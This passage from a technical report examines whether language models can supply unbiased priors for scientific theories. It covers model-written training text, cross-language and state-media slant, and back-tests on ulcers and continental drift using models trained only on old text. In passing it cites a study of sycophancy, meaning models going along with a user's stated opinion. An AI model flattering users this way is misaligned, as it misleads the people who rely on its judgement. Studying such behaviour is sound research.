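If s is 24%, a theory that models mention half as often as people do loses 0.2 bits, and one they never mention loses 0.4 bits. If s is 89%, the losses are 0.8 and 3.2 bits. The current share of text whose content came from models is probably well below 89%, since so much of their use in science is editing. The losses are therefore likely to be small for now compared with the popularity effects described earlier.

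If people keep writing about the theory at the same rate, the loss can't exceed −log₂(1 − s), however many times the cycle repeats. This limit no longer holds if people rely on models to learn which theories exist and stop writing about the ones that models leave out. In either case, the theory's prior falls even though no experiment has produced evidence against it. Preference training can narrow a model's answers further.

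### Variety of claims in recent models

If each generation of models were losing ideas, later models should make less varied claims. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested this with 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They used 200 prompts on each of 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, their measure is

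effective number of claims = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Ten equally common claims score 10, and the score falls as a few claims come to dominate.

Variety rose over time in every model family except Qwen. This is evidence against a general narrowing so far. GPT-5 had the highest score of any model, 2,621, but up to 40 pages of Google results on each topic scored at least 3,110. Giving models search results increased their variety, and larger models were less varied than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues left out niche topics, though, and their measure counts false claims as well as true ones. The models also differ in much more than the amount of model-written text in their training data.

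Web text itself may have become less varied. The study behind the 35% estimate found that meanings became less diverse as the model-written share rose. However, its abstract, as quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), reports no statistically significant evidence of lower factual accuracy.

Overall variety is a poor test for the loss of one rare theory. The ulcer answers, at 900, 99 for stress and 1 for the bacterium, have an effective number of 1.39. If the bacterium disappears and stress rises to 100, the effective number falls only to 1.38.

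### Comparing models on a fixed list

A builder can look for lost theories directly by comparing an older and a newer model:

1. List minority hypotheses from review articles published before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Choose ones on which researchers have published little since, so that new evidence can't explain a change.
2. Make a second list of rival theories that are both well documented. If the gaps between these also widen, the newer model is simply more confident about everything.
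3. Find two base models from the same family and of similar size, one with a training cut-off before late 2022 and one with a recent cut-off.
4. Score each minority hypothesis against its mainstream rival with both models, using the same wordings and prompt, and record the change in the odds in bits.

Suppose the minority hypotheses lose 2 bits on average and the gaps between well-documented rivals widen by 0.5 bits, leaving an unexplained loss of 1.5 bits. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 4 bits and each list has 50 entries, the standard error of that difference is 0.8 bits, so the loss could be due to chance. With 200 entries in each list, the standard error falls to 0.4 bits and the loss is clear. Different filtering or training methods may still have caused it, but the newer model's lower weight is unjustified whatever the cause.

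The builder should also check whether the newer model still proposes the hypotheses. If the older model generated each of 50 hypotheses once in 1,000 tries, about 18 of them should be missing from 1,000 new answers by chance alone, but 35 missing would be strong evidence of a loss.

The number of theories that appear only once also gives an estimate of the total probability the model puts on theories that haven't come up. If 20 theories appear exactly once in 1,000 answers, that probability is about 20/1,000, or 2%. A much lower figure for the newer model suggests that it has fewer rare theories left to produce, so more sampling is unlikely to find the missing ones. Papers published before late 2022 are a better place to look.

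## Measuring cultural, linguistic and political slant

A model may assign the same theory a higher probability in English than in Chinese, and models from different countries may assign it different probabilities. A builder who runs the earlier checks in only one language will miss differences between languages. For a prior, slant matters only when it changes the probability of an empirical claim, such as "the death penalty lowers the murder rate", and not a value judgement, such as "the death penalty is wrong". Most research on slant has measured opinions or attitudes, so its results apply to priors only indirectly.

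### How slant enters

One source of slant is the mix of languages and places in the training text. A model draws most heavily on text in the language of the prompt, but English text also affects its answers in other languages. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked three models at what age children should receive various vaccine doses. They asked in the main languages of 59 countries, without naming a country. Where a country's official age differed from the American one, the models still gave the American age 51–69% of the time.

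States and campaigns also publish in bulk. Waight and colleagues searched 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long stretches of wording shared with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. About 1.6% of the documents matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was 3–24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, but close to the overall rate among those that mentioned football or the weather. Theories with no political significance are therefore probably less exposed to this material. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who filtered by web address would miss most of them.

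The researchers trained Llama 2 13B further on such text to measure its effect. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answer to "Is China an autocracy?" had changed from yes to no, but it stayed yes after training on the same amount of ordinary Chinese web text. The experiment is only a rough guide to commercial models, because Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese and the articles were added late in its training.

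A state can also suppress disagreement in web text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, gives the example of Russian law, which effectively criminalises public disagreement with the state's position on LGBT rights. Russian web text on the subject therefore mostly reflects one view, whether or not that view is right.

The developer is the third source of slant. TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their training text, so the result depends on what they counted as propaganda. Tuning can have a stronger effect. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

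### Studies of opinion

Santurkar and colleagues used methods from opinion research to find out whose views language models express. Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked the same question about opinions around the world. Buyl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had popular models describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgements in the descriptions varied with the region a model came from and, for the same model, with the language used. All three studies measured opinions, and a model's description of a politician can be disapproving but still accurate about what the politician did.

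Waight and colleagues also measured favourability, but their design isolates the effect of language better. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English and translated each pair of answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which prompt each answer came from, chose the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, so a generally warmer tone in Chinese doesn't explain the result.

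The researchers then compared 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press was, the more answers in its language tended to favour the government relative to answers in English. Messing (2026), a co-author, repeated the comparison with current models and 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourability. Countries with a less free press differ from others in many ways, so the correlation alone doesn't identify the cause. The researchers write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past.

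Messing also ranked nine current models by how favourable their answers were to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the most favourable answers in both English and Chinese. Its tuning or its training text could explain this.

Language affects some models' answers much more than others'. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put the same Swiss popular votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and Mistral did so on only 50.0%. The effect of language also depends on the questionnaire. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), scores on two political tests both shifted with the language, but in different patterns. Both papers measured opinions, but their results suggest that a builder can't reuse a correction for slant from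 one model or questionnaire on another.

### True and false claims in several languages

Factual claims with known answers give more direct evidence. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) scored 750 true and 750 false claims in eight languages by how much more likely a model was to produce "TRUE" than "FALSE" as its next token. For five of the eight models, the table shows the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scored higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

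| Model and parameters | English | Average of seven other languages | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.523 (Arabic) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.585 (Arabic) |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.762 (Chinese) |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.862 (Chinese) |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.820 (Chinese) |

The average gap over all eight models was 0.046, and the two smallest models accounted for most of it. The paper lists DeepSeek-67B's Arabic score as 0.642 but gives an average that implies about 0.86. It describes the claims as a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, but its appendix lists BMLAMA-53, a collection of encyclopedic facts, as their only source. The claims therefore test general knowledge and have little bearing on disputed science.

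A model can score low even when its internal states contain the relevant information. A simple classifier using the small Llama model's internal states separated true from false claims in Arabic with a score of 0.871, although the model's own answers were close to guesses. Ahmad and colleagues attribute slightly more than half of the average gap to weaker information in the internal states, and the rest to the model failing to use that information in its answers.

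This measure can also miss a shift that matters for a prior. If a model's log probability for every claim were 3 bits lower in Turkish than in English, true claims would still outscore false ones equally often in both languages. *SWORD* (2026) found a related problem when testing true statements and distorted versions of them. Qwen3 models seemed consistent across languages on the distorted statements only because they tended to answer "False" in every language.

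The language of the instructions also affects calibration. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, had ten models answer questions in six languages and then judge whether their own answers were true. With the question and answer held fixed, changing the language of the request for a judgement moved the calibration error by up to 0.04. This is small compared with the overall error of 0.27–0.37, but it comes from a change unrelated to the content of the claim.

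### Medical and environmental claims

Few studies appear to have tested whether models judge scientific claims differently depending on the language, and the clearest test concerns health. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, asked seven models, in 21 languages, whether the evidence supported each of 1,975 nutrition and health claims that British and EU regulators had authorised. The models accepted about 97% of the claims in English, 98% in Portuguese, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian.

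Every claim in this test counted as true, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. Suppose, for illustration, that the models also accept 50% of false claims in English but only 20% in Persian. A "yes" in English would then multiply the odds that a claim is true by 97/50, or about 1.9. A "yes" in Persian would multiply them by 89/20, or about 4.5, so it would be stronger evidence despite the lower Persian score.

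Garg and Fetzer also tested the models on 9,088 true and false public-health claims, without comparing languages. The models were wrong about 28–44% of the time overall, and did particularly badly on claims from scientific abstracts on Nature's website. For someone building a prior in English, the type of source may matter as much as language does in other cases.

Neither test covers claims that a state has promoted. Garg and Fetzer mention one example, the claim by Chinese state media during the COVID-19 pandemic that traditional Chinese medicine had cured more than 90% of cases in Hubei province. A useful test would measure whether models assign that claim a higher probability in Chinese than in English, but their study did not cover remedies specific to one culture.

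Other related work does not measure plausibility. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (2025) found notable differences between answers to the same questions in English and in other languages, but it compared the content of the answers, not their probabilities. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) includes statements about climate change. One prompt attributes to a friend the view that we are the last generation able to address climate change, and asks whether the model agrees. This tests how readily a model goes along with an opinion, which is a poor guide to how it would judge a finding about sea levels.

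### Different evidence or a different question

A difference between languages need not be a bias. Japanese medical journals may contain trials that English ones don't, so a model prompted in Japanese could be drawing on better evidence. The model may also interpret the translated question differently. In the vaccine question, for example, the right age for a dose depends on the country, and the prompt didn't name one. Among countries whose schedules differ from the American one, Waight and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more likely to give the local age if nearly all speakers of the language lived there, presumably because it used the language as a clue to the country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) similarly found that seven American and Chinese models assumed different jurisdictions for English and Chinese prompts about law and public services. Adapting an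 answer to the reader can be desirable in medicine too, and *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) treats the choice between adaptation and consistency as an open question.

Differences in the evidence available in each language can explain why a model gives the same claim different probabilities in different languages. If the question really is the same, the model should still give one probability, because it has learned from the text in every language and should combine all the evidence. If it gives a claim log-odds of +1 bit in English and −2 bits in Japanese, at least one answer must be 1.5 bits or more from the correct value, but the gap alone doesn't show which.

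Back-translation tests whether a translated question keeps its meaning. The builder translates the claim into the other language, has a different translator turn it back into English, and compares the result with the original. Garg and Fetzer used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to translate in both directions. They measured an average similarity in meaning of 0.91, where 1 is identical, and took this as a sign that mistranslation explained little of the gap. But a high average can hide small changes that matter, such as "may prevent" becoming "prevents", and the second translation can repair an error in the first. Human checking is safer. Yeom and colleagues had people review 144 professionally translated items from a multiple-choice exam, and the reviewers found major defects in 38. In 23, the answer options no longer matched the original.

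Claims with known answers can be used to test in which language a model is more reliable. If a model separates true from false claims better in Japanese than in English on settled questions in the same field, its Japanese answer to an open question deserves more weight. If it does worse in Japanese, better local evidence is unlikely to explain why its Japanese and English answers to the open question differ.

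### Auditing a prior for slant

The builder should first write each theory so that it has only one reading. "Antibiotics help with ulcers" doesn't specify the patients, the antibiotics or what counts as help. "In adults with stomach ulcers, antibiotics that kill *H. pylori* reduce recurrence within a year" is much harder to misread. A specialist who speaks both languages should check the translation, and the builder should score the back-translation along with the original. If the two English versions get similar scores but the foreign version gets a different one, a change of meaning is less likely to explain the difference.

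Next, the builder asks the model whether each claim is true, changing only the language of the claim, and then repeats the test with the instructions translated as well. Yeom and colleagues kept "True" and "False" in English because, in most of their models, at least one of the translated words spans several tokens in French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. If the model reasons before answering, it should always reason in the same language, because in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), a study of moral judgements, changing the language of the reasoning had about twice the effect of changing the language of the question. If the provider hides the probabilities, the builder can sample answers, translate them into English and count them, as *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) did.

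The score for each claim, in bits, is

log-odds = log₂(P("True") / P("False"))

The table gives invented scores for the two ulcer theories.

| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid theory | +3 | +1 | +3 |
| Bacterial theory | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Acid's lead | 4 | 4 | 1 |

In language A, both theories score 2 bits lower than in English, so the model just answers "False" more readily and the acid theory's lead is unchanged. In language B, the lead is 3 bits smaller, which suggests slant between the theories. The builder should compare those 3 bits with how much the lead changes when someone rewords both claims in English. If rewording also changes it by 3 bits, the difference may have nothing to do with language.

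The last step is to repeat the test on settled pairs of claims from the same field, each with an accurate claim and a false rival. Half of the pairs should be cases in which a government, industry or campaign promoted the accurate claim, and half should be cases in which it promoted the false one. Suppose the accurate claim leads by these average amounts:

| | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
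| Accurate claim promoted | +4.5 bits | +5 bits |
| False claim promoted | +3.5 bits | −3 bits |
| Effect of truth | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Effect of promotion | 0.5 bits | 4 bits |

As in the earlier test for popular errors, the two effects are half the sum and half the difference of the first two rows. In language B, promotion affects the score much more than truth does. If the health ministry of a country where language B is spoken had campaigned for the bacterial theory, the campaign could explain the whole 3-bit difference on the open question, and the English score would be the better starting point.

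A misconception common to all the languages tested produces no gap between them, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) handles this by analysing consistency separately for pairs of answers that are both right, both wrong or split, and a builder can do the same with the settled claims. Running the set on a base model and its tuned version helps locate the source of any slant. If only the tuned version favours the promoted claims, the slant probably came from tuning. If both do, the training text is the more likely source, and a model from another country, trained on a different mix of text, is worth testing next.

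## Testing the prior on past scientific revolutions

Most checks so far use settled questions, whose answers are usually in a current model's training data. A harder check is whether a prior learned from the text available in 1925 or 1980 would have delayed support for a theory that scientists later accepted. This requires a model trained only on text from before the change and a record of the evidence that came afterwards.

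### Ulcers and continental drift

In 1980 doctors had good reasons to blame acid for ulcers. Drugs that reduced acid healed ulcers, although the ulcers usually came back when treatment stopped. The stomach seemed too acidic for bacteria to live in, and in 1954 Eddy Palmer had looked for spiral bacteria in more than 1,000 stomach biopsies and found none.

Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then examined 100 patients in Perth, Australia, and reported in *The Lancet* in 1984 that they had found curved bacteria in all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers and in about half of the others. If the bacteria had nothing to do with ulcers, the chance of finding them in all 13 would be about 1 in 8,000, so the result favours a link by 13 bits. But it isn't evidence against a sceptic's theory that the bacteria move into stomachs that are already inflamed, because that theory predicts the same pattern.

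Treatment trials could distinguish between the two. In a trial published by Hentschel and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993, all patients took an acid-reducing drug and half also took antibiotics. Within a year, ulcers had returned in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the others. In 1994 a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

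Continental drift took longer to be accepted. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined, and pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on either side of the Atlantic. Many geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. The physicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move a continent. Wegener also concluded from his own measurements that Greenland was moving by metres a year, when it moves a few centimetres at most. Most geologists in Britain and America rejected the theory.

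The evidence that changed geologists' minds about continental drift came mainly from magnetism. In the 1950s, old rocks in Europe and North America gave different histories of the magnetic pole's position, which made sense if the continents had moved. In the 1960s, ships found bands of alternating magnetic direction on the ocean floor, in nearly mirror-image patterns on the two sides of a mid-ocean ridge. If the sides were unrelated and each direction equally likely, ten successive bands would match about once in 1,000 times. The land-bridge theory had explained the fossils fairly well, but it did not predict these magnetic findings.

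A language model trained on the literature of the time would have given low priors to continental drift and to the bacterial theory of ulcers. The priors would have been low partly for good reasons, since Wegener had no workable mechanism for drift and Palmer had looked for bacteria in the stomach and found none. They would also have been low because people repeated the accepted view so often.

### Kuhn, Salmon and Earman

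In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework they don't question. Results that don't fit the framework accumulate, and if they lead to a crisis, a new framework may replace the old one. Kuhn denied that any neutral procedure settles the choice between frameworks. In a later essay he listed five things scientists want from a theory (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) and pointed out that reasonable people weigh them differently.

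Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions suggests a problem with learning a prior from text. Most of the literature comes from normal science, where authors rarely discuss alternatives to the framework they take for granted. So a shortage of text about a rival framework reflects what people were working on more than evidence against the rival.

Wesley Salmon replied in "Rationality and Objectivity in Science, or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes" (1990) that Bayes' rule has room for much of what Kuhn described. Judgements about consistency and simplicity can go into the prior, which Salmon wanted to base on experience of what kinds of theories have succeeded. With E for the evidence, his rule is to prefer a new theory to an old one when

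P(E | new) / P(E | old) > P(old) / P(new)

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule from the start of this report. Salmon favoured comparing two theories because it avoids asking how probable the evidence would be under theories nobody has thought of yet. He thought that question was hopeless because answering it would mean predicting the future of science. A string probability doesn't meet his standard for a prior, because a theory can be rare in print even though theories of its kind have a good record. Germ theories of disease, for example, had an excellent record by 1980.

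John Earman's *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) discusses theories nobody has thought of yet. A Bayesian can reserve some probability for "something else" and give part of it to a new theory when someone proposes one. Earman calls this shaving off, and objects that each new theory leaves less for the next. If the reserve starts at 1% and every new theory gets half of what remains, the tenth starts at about 0.001%, a penalty of nearly 17 bits for being proposed late. In more radical revolutions, the range of theories that people take seriously changes, and Earman thinks scientists then reassign their probabilities using plausibility arguments, which Bayes' rule doesn't supply.

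A system that draws its theories from a language model has the same problem. It needs to set aside some probability for theories it hasn't listed, and someone has to decide how to increase that probability again when every listed theory fits badly.

### How much evidence overcomes a penalty

Suppose the prior odds are K to 1 against the accurate theory, and each experiment favours it by a factor of L. The number of experiments needed to raise its posterior to p is

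n = log(K × p / (1 − p)) / log L

The table gives n for a posterior of 95%, rounded up.

| Odds against | Bits | Each result favours it 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 million to 1 | 20 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| 140 trillion to 1 | 47 | 52 | 16 | 8 |

A good clinical trial can seem to overcome any of these penalties by itself. Suppose the two theories predict the 1993 recurrence rates for patients on antibiotics: 8% if bacteria cause the ulcers, and 86% if antibiotics make no difference. A patient who stays well then favours the bacterial theory by 92 to 14, or 2.7 bits, and one who relapses counts against it by 3.4 bits. If the bacterial theory is true, the average is 2.2 bits per patient in its favour, so 50 patients would provide about 110 bits.

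That total isn't credible, because the trial might be faulty. If there is one chance in 1,000 that something else produced the result (such as an error in assigning patients, or a drug that heals ulcers in some other way), the trial can't raise the theory's odds by much more than a factor of 1,000, however many patients it has. Overcoming odds of a million to one against the theory then takes at least two trials whose possible faults are unrelated. If the prior penalised the theory by 47 bits, reaching even odds would take about five such trials.

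With most nonzero priors, results this strong would still have made the bacterial theory probable fairly quickly. A low prior does more harm before the results exist, because a system that uses its prior to choose experiments may never culture the biopsies.

### Models trained only on old text

Telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of what came later, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments*. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on only text written before a chosen date.

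The largest model described here is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released with *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters. Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, is a family of models with 4 billion parameters each and training data cut-offs at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to a summary on daily.dev.

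These dates suit continental drift. Talkie's cut-off falls after the main arguments against Wegener, and researchers could use the Ranke family to see how the prior for drift changed as those arguments accumulated. The ulcer case would need a cut-off around 1980, which neither Talkie nor the Ranke family has. The other time-limited models of English that Luo and colleagues list stop in 1963 or earlier, or in 2000 or later. Copyright is one obstacle to filling this gap. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 because that was the limit of the US public domain.

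The models are also weak at science. On a set of harder school science questions, most with four options, Talkie's base model got 35.6% right and TypewriterLM's 27.9%, compared with 51.6% for Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library and only 0.13% from Royal Society papers, so the probability it gives a physical theory will be weak evidence of what physicists thought. Yakura and colleagues point out more generally that talking to a time-limited model doesn't establish what people of its period believed.

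### Surprise at later events

Developers check the cut-offs by measuring a model's surprisal on descriptions of dated events. Levine and colleagues used nearly 5,000 descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Talkie's surprisal was higher for events after 1930, rising most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s and then levelling off.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. Each prompt asked what the model thought about an event. They measured the surprisal of the event's description and year, then divided it by the length of that text in bytes (a byte is roughly one English letter).

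| Base model, except Llama | Cut-off | Bits per byte, events before | Bits per byte, events after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (tuned) | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Llama, the modern comparison, has the highest ratio, but only 38 of the events fall after its cut-off. Its surprisal stayed flat or fell slightly across the earlier decades, while the time-limited models' surprisal began to rise near their own cut-offs, so the later events were not simply harder for every model to predict.

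Talkie's rise of 0.467 bits per byte comes to about 47 bits over a 100-byte sentence. For several reasons, a builder can't treat this as the penalty a later discovery would incur under a 1930 prior, which would mean odds of about 140 trillion to 1 against it.

Prior odds compare rival answers to one question, but this test compares two different sets of sentences, none of which is paired with a rival. Unfamiliar names add surprisal whatever the sentence claims. Suppose a model with a 1913 cut-off assigns 60 bits of surprisal to "Czecho-Slovakia becomes a republic" and 59 bits to "Czecho-Slovakia becomes a kingdom" (invented numbers). Both are very surprising because the country's name was new, but the odds between them are only 2 to 1 in favor of the kingdom. Total surprisal also grows with the length of the description, so a 200-byte description of the same event would have 93 bits.

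The rise may also occur because the training text lacks sources on later events, even when those events are plausible. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) tested a model trained on classical Chinese texts from before 1840, using year-by-year histories compiled by later scholars. Relative to a modern model, its surprisal was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. The increase began before 1840 because the court chronicles in the training text mostly end in 1820. In a series of smaller models, adding later court records cut the increase from 33% to 16%.

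An elicited belief is closer to a prior because it is a judgement about the event itself. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie, asked whether a second world war was coming, answered no but warned that a spark could set Europe alight. However, this answer comes from the tuned version of Talkie, whose training used a modern model as a judge.

### Later knowledge in the training text

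A time-limited model is useful for this purpose only if its training data contains no information from after the cut-off. An earlier, smaller Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his legislation. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though its output described such a war as unlikely.

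To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked models about 1,744 events and had a modern model mark the answers. Talkie's tuned version added correct information about 0.9% of the events after its cut-off, and one tuned version of TypewriterLM did so for 0.6%. The share of later events in the training text is probably larger than these rates, because the models also failed on many events from before their cut-offs. TypewriterLM added correct information about only 20.3% of the events before 1913. If leaked events were as easy to recall as those, about 3% of the later events would be in its training text. The true share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and so is harder to recall, or lower, if some of the correct answers were guesses.

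Library catalogues often date a journal by the year it began, so a filter that keeps everything from before 1914 can leak a volume from decades later into the training data. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about Czechoslovakia to a series on mineral resources that started in 1882, and an earlier version's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a congressional journal that started in 1789. Scientists publish mostly in journals, so this error is more likely to affect a test on scientific theories than one on novels.

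The surprise test doesn't reliably catch such leaks. Liu searched the Chinese training text for later material, using signs that weren't part of the cleaning rules, and found at least four whole books from after 1840 and 2,741 notes in a medical classic by its 1924 editor. None of the tests on the model had revealed them.

GPT-1900 has a similar problem. The standard base model, which is the version in the table above, was trained on some data from after 1900, according to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. The developer has since trained a version on cleaner data.

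### From events to theories

Tests on theories are much rarer than tests on events. Levine and colleagues suggest checking whether a model can arrive at inventions and papers that came after its training text, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. They report no results for either.

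GPT-1900's developer has tried something like this with physics. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained by reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, including the photoelectric effect and the radiation from hot bodies. The model had to reason about why the old theory failed, and it scored 0.58 on the developer's physics test.

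Leakage makes this hard to interpret as a rediscovery of quantum theory. The card *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes the physics models' foundation as further trained on physics texts from before 1905, and Max Planck had introduced energy quanta in December 1900. A sister model, *GPT-1905*, is supposed to cover Planck's early work, and would be fairer to test on special relativity, which Einstein published later in 1905. The training also rewarded the model for answers about these anomalies, and rewards can introduce hindsight if their designer knows which answers turned out to be right.

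Even a clear success wouldn't measure the model's prior. The model is given the anomalous results first, so its answer is closer to a posterior, and it has to invent the theory as well as judge it. Anyone building a prior from the model needs to know what probability it gives to quantum theory or continental drift when someone else has written the theory down. This task is also easier for current time-limited models. In the Chronologic benchmark, models trained only on historical text did best when Underwood and colleagues scored ready-made answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models at writing their own.

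Hendrik Lorentz's theory of motion and light would make a good test case, because its mature version predicts the same measurements as special relativity. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore 1, so any difference in their posterior probabilities comes from the prior.

Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, tested whether systems can generate questions that later research takes up. The systems used astronomy papers published through 2020, and judges compared their questions with papers from 2021 to 2026. Later papers dealt with 96% of the questions from a directly prompted language model and 73% of those from random templates. But none of the model's 125 questions had a premise that later papers refuted, compared with 13% of the questions from a method that started from the structure of the evidence in the earlier papers. The directly prompted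 model found topics that astronomers would work on, but not the accepted claims that would soon be refuted.

Other designs also avoid leakage. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a result from a model, along with every path that leads to it, and then testing whether the model can derive it again. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests artificial worlds with hidden laws. These can test whether a system discovers laws, but not whether popular opinion distorts its prior, because an artificial world has no literature.

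### Including the theories that failed

Most theories that contradicted the literature of their day were wrong, though stories about Wegener and Marshall make any low prior look like a mistake. Edward Rosenow argued in 1916 that streptococci cause ulcers. Johannes Fibiger won the 1926 Nobel Prize in medicine for work that seemed to show a parasitic worm causing stomach cancer in rats. Later researchers rejected both claims. A prior that gave high probability to every infectious theory of stomach disease would have been right about Marshall's theory but wrong about these two.

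A test that uses only the famous successes therefore favors priors that too readily give high probabilities to theories that go against the accepted view. Suppose there were 200 such theories and ten turned out to be right. The table compares three priors, each of which gives all 200 theories the same probability. As before, the penalty is minus log₂ of the probability the prior gave to the actual outcome, which here is success or failure.

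| Probability given to every dissenting theory | Average penalty, ten successes only | Average penalty, all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 5% | 4.3 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 0.1% | 10.0 bits | 0.50 bits |

The 50% prior scores best on the successful theories alone, but worst of the three on all 200. The best uniform prior is 5%, the fraction of theories that succeeded. A language model's prior is worth having if it scores better than this uniform prior. To do so, it must give higher probabilities, on average, to the theories that later succeeded than to those that failed.

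The theories have to be chosen by a rule that ignores how they turned out. Someone building the test could take every dissenting theory discussed in a fixed set of review articles and conference proceedings from 1920 to 1930, for example. Choosing from memory would include continental drift but miss forgotten theories about streptococci. Each theory and the rival accepted at the time need to be worded in the language of the period and at equal length, because style affects the scores.

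Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about the forces and the speed, so "the continents have moved apart" and "tidal forces move the continents" should also be separate entries with separate outcomes.

Mao's protocol is useful for the next stage. It fixes the list and the model's probabilities before anyone opens the later literature. Judges then record whether that literature supported, refuted or weakened each claim, or left it open. Judges may disagree more than expected. When two people independently labelled the outcomes of astronomy questions, their agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Frontier models agreed with one another at 0.60, so using their agreement as the measure would have made the labels look far more reliable than they were. For historical theories, at least two historians should label every entry, and the builder should set aside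 any they label differently.

Before scoring, the builder searches the training text for later terms such as "plate tectonics" and asks the model for details that only a later reader could know. The builder then drops any theory with signs of leakage, whether it proved right or wrong. The base model is safer to score than a tuned one, since tuning can bring in modern judgements.

The test should then compare the model's prior with two simple ones, one that assigns every theory the overall success rate and one based on how many documents of the period supported each theory. If the model's prior does no better than the document count, it adds no information beyond each theory's popularity. A test on the Ranke models could also check whether the probability of each successful theory rose between 1913 and 1946 as evidence for it appeared.

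The main difficulty is the small number of successes. In 95% of tests with ten successes and 190 failures, a model that guessed at random would rank a success above a failure between 32% and 68% of the time. With 40 successes and 160 failures, the range narrows to 40–60%. Getting 40 successes would probably require pooling several fields and counting modest upsets along with revolutions.

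## Avoiding counting the same evidence twice

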